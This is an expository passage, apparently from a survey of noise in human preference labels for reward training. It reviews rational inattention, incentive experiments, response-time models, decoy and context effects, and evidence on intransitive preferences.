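The theory of rational inattention treats accuracy as something people buy with effort. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each is equally likely to be the correct one, and that a correct choice earns R. Someone who is right with probability p expects to earn pR. The standard version of the theory measures attention by mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In this case it is zero for a coin toss and rises to ln 2, or 0.69, for certainty. If each unit costs κ, the person chooses p to maximise

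pR − κ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

A small increase in p gains R per unit of accuracy and costs κ ln[p/(1 − p)]. At the best p these are equal, so ln[p/(1 − p)] = R/κ, and the error rate is

1 / [1 + exp(R/κ)]

This is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward gap replaced by R/κ, the stakes divided by the cost of attention. The person errs 27 percent of the time if R equals κ, and 5 percent if R is three times κ. When people keep the option they choose, R is the utility gap, so the theory offers one reason why errors might follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For an annotator, R is the benefit of giving a correct label. If there is no benefit, the theory predicts a 50 percent error rate on every pair, however large the difference in quality.

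*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested the formula with a task that anyone can get right by counting. 52 students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red, with no time limit. Each student answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, depending on the level, and each point was worth a 1 percent chance of winning $40. Only one question counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest level and 19 cents at the highest.

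Accuracy rose from 67 percent at 5 points to 75 percent at 95 points. Students worked harder for more money, but the increase was far smaller than the formula predicts. An accuracy of 67 percent at 5 points implies a κ of about 7. With that κ, students should have been right 99.7 percent of the time at 40 points, but they were right 71 percent of the time.

Pooling the students exaggerates this failure, because some guessed at every reward level and others counted carefully even for 5 points. But it also appears within individual students. Dean and Neligh compared each student's accuracy at different rewards, and accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly faster in only 8.

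Another of their experiments kept the payment fixed and varied the difficulty. Twenty-three students judged, for $10, whether the number of red balls was above or below a midpoint near 50. The Shannon formula predicts the same error rate for 51 red balls as for 60, since a correct answer pays the same. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each additional ball of distance from the midpoint. Difficulty therefore affects errors even when the stakes do not change, so a single cost of attention cannot describe both an easy pair and a hard one. In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) report that the best-fitting model lets some situations be harder to tell apart than others and allows a more flexible response to rewards.

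Attention also depends on which other options are available. In a third experiment, students could take a safe 50 points or a risky option that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49, so counting was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added an option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Students now had a reason to count, and when there were 51 red balls, they chose the original risky option 56 percent of the time instead of 28 percent. If their attention had stayed the same, adding an option could not have made them choose the original risky one more often.

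### When more effort does not help

Counting balls for longer makes an answer more accurate, but many human errors do not shrink with more time. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people are known to get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. The table compares the two groups on the five tasks with a simple right answer.

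| Task | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, high bonus | Extra time with high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Judging what a positive medical test or similar evidence means, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| The same kind of problem, in numbers of cases | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Choosing which cards could disprove a rule | 19% | 14% | 30% |
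| The same problem, as enforcing a bar's age limit | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the improvement on the arithmetic puzzles was statistically significant. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, so the ball seems to cost 10 but costs 5. Checking the tempting answer shows that it is wrong. The other problems require an idea that may not come with more time. A sixth task measured how far an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates, and the high bonus did not reduce the shift.

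Across all six tasks, students with the high bonus took 39 percent longer. Within each bonus level, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. Students were about equally confident whatever the bonus. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to forecast the effect of the high bonus, and most overestimated it. On average, the 68 forecasters predicted that it would improve performance by about 25 percent.

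Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reached a similar view in a 1999 review of experiments with smaller payments. As Enke and colleagues quote them, "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives." The Nairobi experiment extends this to very large payments, although only for reasoning problems that most people find hard. Results were also almost the same with the standard bonus as with no bonus. The unpaid questions always came first, so this comparison is less reliable, but it suggests people make an effort even when a correct answer earns them nothing.

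### When higher stakes change the preference

Enke and colleagues chose problems with objectively correct answers because raising the stakes can change which option a person prefers when the right choice depends on their tastes. They cite Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 work on risk aversion as one study in which behaviour changed with the stakes.

A person's true preference can change with the stakes. Someone who has $100 and values wealth by its natural logarithm can take $4 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 4.653 against 4.644. If both prizes are multiplied by 100, the certain $400 has a higher expected utility than the 50 percent chance of $1,000, 6.21 against 5.80. Taking the gamble at low stakes and the certain payment at high stakes is therefore correct, but an experimenter who took the high-stakes choice as the true preference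 would count the low-stakes one as an error.

Bonuses for annotators could have a similar effect. To pay for correct labels, a developer needs a standard of correctness, and for most chatbot answers the obvious standard is agreement with other annotators. An annotator who prefers brief answers but expects the others to choose long ones would earn more by choosing the long one. The labels would agree more often, but the developer would learn less about what this annotator wants.

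### What response times reveal

People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally. The drift-diffusion model, widely used in psychology and neuroscience, explains this by assuming that people gradually accumulate noisy evidence as they decide. The model represents the evidence as a marker that starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, each at distance b from the start. The marker drifts toward the better answer at a speed v, which depends on the utility gap, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when it reaches a boundary. A more cautious person has a larger b and so waits for more evidence.

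If the noise has a standard size, the model gives simple formulas:

- Error rate: 1 / [1 + exp(2bv)]
- Average decision time: (b/v) tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 toward 1

When the boundary is fixed, the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv. The first three rows below correspond to the gaps of 1, 3 and 5 from the earlier three-pair example. Times are in arbitrary units.

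| Drift v | Errors, b = 1 | Time, b = 1 | Errors, b = 2 | Time, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.92 | 11.9% | 3.05 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.2% | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.7% | 0.39 | 0.005% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.20 | under 0.001% | 0.40 |

In the model, the utility gap is separate from the effort a person makes. Choices are faster and more accurate when the gap is larger, and slower but more accurate when the person is more cautious. A slow answer can therefore come from a close pair or a careful judge, and response time alone is not enough to tell which. In this simple version, correct and wrong choices on the same pair take equally long on average. Discarding slow labels would mostly remove labels on close pairs, including correct ones.

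The formulas also suggest why more effort might not correct a bias. The earlier judge's preference for length turned a true advantage of 0.5 for the shorter answer into a gap of −0.5. With b at 1, the marker drifts slowly toward the wrong answer, and the judge is wrong 62 percent of the time. If a bonus makes the judge twice as cautious, raising b to 2, the error rate rises to 73 percent because the judge gathers more of the same biased evidence. More time helps only if it changes what the judge notices, for example if the judge sees that the longer answer repeats itself.

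### Training on response times

Response times are most informative when choices reveal little about the strength of a preference. A person with a drift of 2.5 and one with a drift of 5 will both choose the better option almost every time, so hundreds of labels might not distinguish them, but the second person takes half as long to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

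One method codes the two choices as +1 and −1, then divides the average choice on a pair by the average decision time. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals the drift rate divided by the decision threshold (v/b), so it measures the strength of the preference directly. In simulations based on three real datasets, a system with limited time to find a person's favourite option made fewer mistakes when it used response times. Response times helped most on pairs with a strong preference and added little on close pairs, where people make most of their errors.

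Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to neural-network reward models. Their training loss tolerates errors in the estimated response times and produced more accurate reward estimates than training on choices alone. One test used about 500,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, but an existing reward model supplied the preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. As in tests with random flips, the data came from the same model of human behaviour that the method assumes.

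Response times might also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 80 percent of people mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and the rest strongly prefer B, with a drift of 4. The average preference favors B by 0.4, but A wins 58 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher. Those who prefer B decide almost four times as fast, so response times reveal that their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together recover the average preference, even if each person answers anonymously and only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result about adapting a model to new people, which is not always possible with labels alone.

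The proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If the people who prefer B answer quickly only because they are hasty, the method will overestimate how strongly they prefer it. A developer could avoid this by comparing each person's response times only with their own, but anonymous data do not allow it.

Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate of the average preference with one built from separate fits to each person's choices. On a scale where 1 means that two estimates point in the same direction, their method reached about 0.998 and a standard Bradley-Terry fit about 0.993. Their method thus reduced the angle of error from roughly 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is a real improvement, but the standard method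 was already close, and this kind of preference has only two features to estimate. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025), an earlier paper, also found that response times improved predictions in an experiment of this kind.

The evidence is less encouraging for chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. This avoids assuming an exact relation between time and preference, and it allows for annotators who work at different speeds. With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary reward model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

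Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the real response times of the 227 annotators in MultiPref and found that they were not a useful guide to preference strength. Agreement among the four annotators on each pair worked much better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

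MultiPref's recorded times probably include much more than the decision, because annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. This may explain the failure. Reading time is another problem for text. At 240 words a minute, the two answers in the earlier necklace example take 102 seconds to read, which could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding between them. Short video clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, may suit the method better because they take only seconds to judge.

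### What this means for annotators

An annotator who earns a fixed sum per label has a reason to hurry. At $1 a label, spending four minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, and spending two minutes earns $30. If a wrong label doesn't reduce the annotator's pay, only conscience, interest in the task and the risk of failing a quality check favour the slower pace. Most annotators probably do try, although rational inattention would predict random labels in this case. The Nairobi students worked about as hard for no bonus as for a small one.

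Low effort would produce errors resembling random flips only if annotators sometimes guessed without looking at the answers. Someone in a hurry may instead rely on whatever is visible at a glance, such as length or formatting, and these errors lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inconsistency in two preference datasets was directionally biased. Practice may reduce simple slips, as it did in the lottery experiments, but it could also teach annotators which shortcuts go unnoticed.

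None of the incentive experiments described here varied the pay of people who label AI outputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions may also distort labels by changing an annotator's state during a session, and proposes a way to audit for this. A direct test of pay would randomly assign annotators to different rates and include pairs in which one answer contains a planted factual error. Because the correct choice on those pairs is known, a bonus could reward accuracy without rewarding agreement. If a higher bonus reduced errors on the planted pairs but didn't change annotators' preference for longer answers, more careful work would be removing careless mistakes but not the length bias.

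## Context effects: when other options change the choice

Better pay might reduce careless mistakes, but the set of options can still affect a judge's choice. A third option that almost nobody wants may change which of the other two people prefer. Psychologists call such shifts context effects. They contradict assumptions that most models of noisy choice share, including the Bradley-Terry model used to train reward models.

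### Two rules that the choice models impose

Luce's rule gives each option a fixed weight. The odds of choosing A over B are w(A)/w(B), and adding a third option leaves both weights unchanged, so the odds stay the same. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, write it as follows, for any two sets S and T that both contain A and B:

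P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T)

The economist Gerard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's rule in 1960. A customer chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of a Beethoven symphony 60 percent of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony by the same orchestra, with a different conductor. The customer has no preference between the two conductors and would choose Debussy over either one 60 percent of the time. Luce's rule therefore gives the Debussy recording a weight of 3 and each Beethoven recording a weight of 2.

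| Recording | Two on offer | Three on offer, Luce's rule | Three on offer, if the two Beethovens split their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| Beethoven, first conductor | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Beethoven, second conductor | – | 29% | 20% |

Under Luce's rule, a customer who prefers Debussy will usually go home with Beethoven, just because the shop stocks it twice.

A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies it. In these models, the person draws a value for each option, independent of what else is available, and picks the option with the highest value. If A has the highest value of three options, it also has the higher value in any pair that includes it, so A cannot be chosen more often from the larger set. Luce's rule and the random preference model are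 both random utility models. A random utility model can also describe Debreu's customer, with Debussy ranked highest in 60 percent of the draws and each Beethoven in 20 percent.

### Similarity, compromise and attraction

Debreu's example illustrates the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. This breaks Luce's rule but not regularity, since no existing option is chosen more often than before.

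In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the middle option more popular relative to the other original option. Suppose buyers split evenly between a $200 camera and a better one at $400, and the shop adds an excellent one at $700. If the shares become 30, 45 and 25 percent, the odds between the first two have moved from 1:1 to 3:2 in favour of the $400 camera. This violates Luce's rule but not regularity, because both shares fell. If the $400 camera's share had risen to 55 percent, the effect would have violated regularity too.

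The attraction effect breaks both conditions. It involves a target, a competitor and a decoy that is plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the competitor. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but its presence leads more people to pick the target.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, demonstrated the effect with 153 business students, who chose between options in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. For example, the target could be a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor a six-pack at $2.60 with a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 is worse than the target but cheaper than the competitor.

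When one group of students saw the sets with a decoy and another saw them without, the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, like the beer rated 40, added 13 points. Decoys that filled the gap on its stronger attribute, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added 4.

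The effect was smaller within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53 percent without a decoy and 56 percent with one. The difference may have been small because some students repeated their earlier choices. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 of 558 cases, about 20 percent, which is similar to the reversal rates in lottery experiments. In 69 of these cases, the student had picked the target when the decoy was present, and in the other 40, the student had picked the competitor. Most of the switching was therefore ordinary inconsistency, but students who switched were more likely to have picked the target when the decoy was present.

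Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, ran a much larger test with 2,293 people, of whom 1,996 saw sets of three. One set included apartment A (7.4 for size and 5.7 for location) and apartment B (5.9 and 7.2). Some participants also saw a decoy for A (6.3 and 5.0), and others saw a decoy for B (5.2 and 6.1). Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, describes the same mirrored design. If nobody picks the decoys and people choose A more often with its own decoy than with B's, they must choose at least one apartment more often with its own decoy than in the plain pair, which breaks regularity.

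Hasan and colleagues found a robust attraction effect across 24 combinations of order, layout and format. Lang's *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (2026), a review of 460 tests of 15 context effects, notes that the effect in this experiment was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers. The effect was strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third.

One possible explanation is that people compare ranks. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) analyse a rule that scores each option by its rank on every attribute, weighted by attention. Suppose both attributes get equal attention, and first, second and third place earn three, two and one points. With its decoy present, apartment A comes first on size and second on location, for five points. B comes last on size and first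 on location, for four. Without the decoy, they tie. The same rule cannot produce the compromise effect, because a middle option that ranks second on both attributes and an extreme option that ranks first on one and last on the other both earn four points. The rule also predicts that the decoy, with three of the twelve points, will get a quarter of the choices, while Huber and colleagues' students picked it 2 percent of the time.

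### The dispute over realistic options

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe the options with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested whether the effect still appears when people see the options, taste them or read descriptions of them in words.

| How the options were described | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
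| Numbers plus pictures or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Their clearest comparison presented the same gambles in two formats. The competitor was a 73 percent chance of $197, the target a 28 percent chance of $516, and the decoy a 23 percent chance of $507. When the chances were written as numbers, the decoy raised the target's share of choices from 14 to 28 percent. When shaded wheels showed the chances, the share rose only from 24 to 26 percent. A second pair of gambles gave the same result.

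Sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the target. With diluted grape Kool-Aid as an option, the share choosing regular grape fell from 53 to 39 percent, although this could be chance. The tests most similar to choosing between chatbot answers described films in words. Here too, adding a decoy, either a poor sequel or a weaker film with the same actor, did not make people more likely to choose the film it resembled.

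Huber and colleagues and the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson replied in 2014. According to Lang, both replies argued that people must be able to see that the decoy is worse than the target, and that the decoy must not be repellent. Some of the tests by Frederick and colleagues are open to these objections. One decoy was a mouldy orange. Another was a hotel room that 13 percent of participants chose, so many evidently did not see it as worse. But the objections do not explain the results with gambles. In the two comparisons of formats, only one of the 324 people who saw a decoy on a wheel chose it. In a third study with wheels, people's estimates of the chances were accurate on average, and 17 of the 271 who saw a decoy chose it. Nearly everyone could evidently see that the decoy was worse, yet it did not make them more likely to choose the target.

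Later work has not settled the matter. Rath (2025) describes an experiment in which Trendl and colleagues met Huber's conditions using real films and found an effect of zero. In his own experiments with visual stimuli, Rath found the effect whenever the decoy was clearly inferior to the target. Hasan and colleagues also found it with bar graphs, but a bar graph still shows each attribute as a separate quantity, unlike a paragraph of text.

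Lang concludes that, of the 15 effects, the attraction and compromise effects have the best evidence of practical relevance, although most experiments use hypothetical purchases. The attraction effect was stronger in one study when people paid real money, and weaker in another when they could try a sample. Annotators usually read the full answers, which is more like trying a sample than comparing ratings. So the attraction effect is probably weak for most chatbot answers, except perhaps when one answer is an obviously worse copy of another.

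### How third options can reach preference labels

For many preference labels, the judge sees only two answers, so no decoy can influence the choice. But inferior copies elsewhere in the dataset can still distort the reward model. Huber and colleagues point out that no single utility scale can represent a decoy, because it would have to lie infinitely far below the target but only a finite distance from the competitor.

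Suppose judges split evenly between the target and the competitor, prefer the target to the decoy 98 percent of the time, and prefer the competitor to the decoy 65 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that the target will beat the competitor 63 percent of the time. The fit overrates the target because the target so often beats the decoy, which is an inferior copy of it. No judge saw all three options together, so this distortion comes entirely from the model.

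Other labels come from rankings. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. If a labeller's choices follow a random utility model, each answer in a pair is as likely to be preferred as it would be if the labeller saw only those two, because the other answers do not affect the values the labeller draws. The similarity effect in Debreu's example would therefore not distort the pairwise labels.

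An attraction effect in a ranking would carry over into the pairs that the developer cuts from it. With a shift of 9.2 points, as in the 1982 experiment, an even split between two answers would become 59 to 41, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.37 under the Bradley-Terry model. An answer that would otherwise win 45 percent of direct comparisons would win 54 percent, so the order of the pair would reverse. The label for these two answers would not show that a decoy had been present. Ranking errors also cluster. A judge who misplaces one answer out of nine can get up to eight pairs wrong, while random flips occur independently across all 36 pairs.

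The similarity effect matters more when judges pick only the best answer. If judges are evenly divided between brevity and detail and must choose among one brief answer and three nearly identical long ones, the brief answer wins half the time and each long one a sixth of the time. Under Luce's rule, these rates imply odds of 3 to 1 for the brief answer over each long one, a reward gap of 1.1. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to be brief, although the judges had no overall preference for brevity. Asking for a full ranking would avoid the problem, since the brief answer would come first in half of the rankings and last in the other half.

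Annotators also judge many items in a row, so earlier items can act as context. Lang's review includes the background contrast effect, in which a trade-off between price and quality in one set of options influences the next choice. Similarly, an annotator who has just read several very long answers might find a moderately long one concise. Showing the pairs in random order keeps this effect from consistently favouring particular answers, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency the effect adds.

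None of these experiments asked people to judge AI outputs. A developer could test for the attraction effect by having some judges rank two answers alone and others rank them alongside a degraded copy of one. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on language models, which is relevant where models replace human annotators. Adding a decoy made Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, choose a cheap target 20 percentage points more often but an expensive one 18 points less often. An instruction-trained version of Mistral chose the expensive target 24 points more often with the decoy, which hardly affected its choice of the cheap one. These models are now old, and the test used products with prices and ratings instead of chatbot answers.

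### Learning context effects from choices

Instead of assuming a particular context effect, a model can estimate how each option changes the appeal of the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, keep the form of Luce's rule but let an option's utility depend on the whole set S:

P(A from S) = exp(u(A, S)) / [sum of exp(u(B, S)) over every option B in S]

They split the utility into parts:

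u(A, S) = v(A) + [sum of v(A; B) over each other option B] + [sum of v(A; B, C) over each pair of other options] + …

Here v(A) is A's utility on its own, and v(A; B) is the change in that utility when B is also available. The change is positive if B is a decoy for A and negative if B is a close substitute. A compromise effect appears as a positive v(A; B, C), where B and C are the extremes on either side of A.

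The number of terms grows very quickly with the number of options, so DeepHalo uses a neural network to calculate them from the options' features. Each layer averages information about all the options into a summary, then uses it to adjust each option. In the basic version, one layer captures the influence of single options, two layers add the influence of pairs, and so on. The developer can therefore limit the complexity of the context effects by choosing the number of layers. On a dataset of shopping trips in San Francisco, a version that stopped at pairs fitted about as well as one with no limit.

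The model's gains on real data are modest. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to people's actual choices in test data. One dataset covers how Londoners travelled, and the other hotel bookings from lists of up to 38 hotels. Multinomial logit is Luce's rule with utilities that depend on features, and RUMnet is a flexible neural network that does not include context effects.

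| Model | London travel | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 42.1% | 7.2% |
| RUMnet | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepHalo | 52.6% | 8.0% |

RUMnet alone achieves about four-fifths of the improvement in London and half of it for hotels. The rest may come from context effects or from a better network. Also, no one assigned the options at random. Tomlinson and Benson used a simpler model, in which the average features of a set can change how much each feature matters. They found that people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more, but they caution that such findings are correlations. A website may show different hotels to people who already intend to spend more.

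Zhang and colleagues mention the training of language models as an application of choice models, but they did not test DeepHalo on preference labels. Two-option labels would not be enough to separate the parts of its formula. When only A and B are available, the utility gap is

[v(A) + v(A; B)] − [v(B) + v(B; A)]

The labels record only this total, so they don't distinguish an answer that is good in itself from one that benefits from the comparison. To estimate how a third answer changes the choice between two others, a developer would need judgements of the same two answers with and without the third.

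## Intransitive choices, in individuals and in pooled labels

Even when judges see only two options at a time, their choices can be inconsistent across pairs. Someone might choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. The model will therefore get at least one of the three pairs wrong, however many labels it is trained on. If each choice in the cycle wins two-thirds of the time and all pairs have equally many labels, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and wrongly predicts a tie for every pair.

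Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for Bradley-Terry scores to exist. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and so must the log-odds around every other loop of comparisons. In the two-thirds cycle, each step contributes 0.69, so the total is 2.08.

Choices can fail this condition without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80 percent of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1.39 instead of zero. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels from a perfect ranking would produce the same percentages, so a nonzero sum does not show that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

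### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment designed to produce them. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
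| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the gamble with the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so the same people might choose e for its better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

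Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and invited back only the eight who had already shown most of this pattern. They had usually chosen the larger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and the better chance between a and e. These eight then judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One of them chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices form a ranking, for five of the eight. Another participant described the rule he had used almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When asked whether it could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

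Because Tversky selected participants with a preliminary test, the experiment cannot show how common cycles are, and he did not claim that it could. He wanted to find out whether anyone would produce them reliably. In a separate session with 36 new students, 13 passed the same test. Only 6 passed when he doubled the differences in chance between neighbouring gambles, which made those differences harder to ignore.

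### Changing preferences can look like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that results like Tversky's do not show intransitive preferences. In their example, a student meets an adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 choices, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent within each day but changes from day to day.

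This is the random preference model, and it does rule out some patterns. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever they do, A also beats C. In general:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against this condition, called the triangle inequality. Six of the eight participants broke it, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, 23 satisfied every inequality exactly. Only two, both from the same student, broke them significantly, and chance alone could produce that many at the usual 5 percent level. The test can detect violations, since it rejected 77 percent of 1,000 simulated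 datasets that broke the inequalities.

### How repeated questions reveal a real cycle

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is weak but objects to using the triangle inequality as the test. One person might switch between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each a third of the time. Another might have the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time, and the opposite cycle the rest of the time. Both would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Both therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, although only the first person's preferences are ever transitive.

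Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses combinations of answers instead of the share of choices on each pair. The experimenter asks every question twice in each session. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a session, though they may change between sessions, and that each pair has its own error rate e. If the person truly prefers A to B in a share p of sessions, the probabilities are:

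- A both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- B both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
- One of each: 2e(1 − e)

The last line does not contain p, so we can find the error rate from reversals within a session and then use the other two lines to find p. Unlike the constant-error model, this one lets the error rate differ between pairs.

Preferences among three options, A, B and C, can form eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Two hypothetical people answer each of three questions (A or B, B or C, C or A) twice per session. The first person's true ranking is always ABC, but they err on 20 percent of answers. The second errs on 5 percent of answers. Their true ranking is also ABC in 90 percent of sessions, but in the other 10 percent their true preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

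| | Fixed ranking, 20% errors | Real cycle in 10% of sessions, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses a given choice within a session | 32% | 9.5% |
| Gives the cycle in the first round | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Gives the cycle in both rounds | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Nobody could tell these two people apart after one round. The first person gives the cycle by accident, when two answers are right and the third is wrong, so a cycle in the first round recurs in the second 13 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). For the second person, it recurs 60 percent of the time.

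In a study of 327 people who chose between gambles like Tversky's, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that only about 1 percent had truly intransitive preferences. Other gambles produce more intransitivity. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three lotteries in which each lottery will probably pay more than one of the others but less than the remaining one. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. They found that such cycles could be the most common pattern.

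In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave four of these sets to students, who made each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Of the 22 students who did not answer at random, 7 had significant cycles at least part of the time. One followed the likelier-winner cycle in about 95 percent of cases. Another gave mostly transitive answers at first, then settled into the cycle and repeated it without a reversal in the last eight sessions. About 14 percent of the estimated true preference patterns were cycles. Three of the seven students satisfied the triangle inequality exactly, so the earlier test would have missed them.

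The model's own weakness is that it counts any change of mind between two questions in the same session as an error. To defend the assumption that preferences stay fixed within a session, Birnbaum cites data from Regenwetter and colleagues, in which 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in rounds that were closer together. This pattern fits preferences that drift slowly better than preferences drawn afresh for every question. Some people seem to have real preference cycles, but these cycles are common only when an experimenter has chosen the options to produce them.

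### Contradictions between choices and valuations

Intransitivity is much more common when people answer different kinds of questions about the same options. In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) asked 274 people to choose between lotteries, to state how much money each lottery was worth to them, and to state what chance of winning €120 would be just as good. Everyone answered each question six times.

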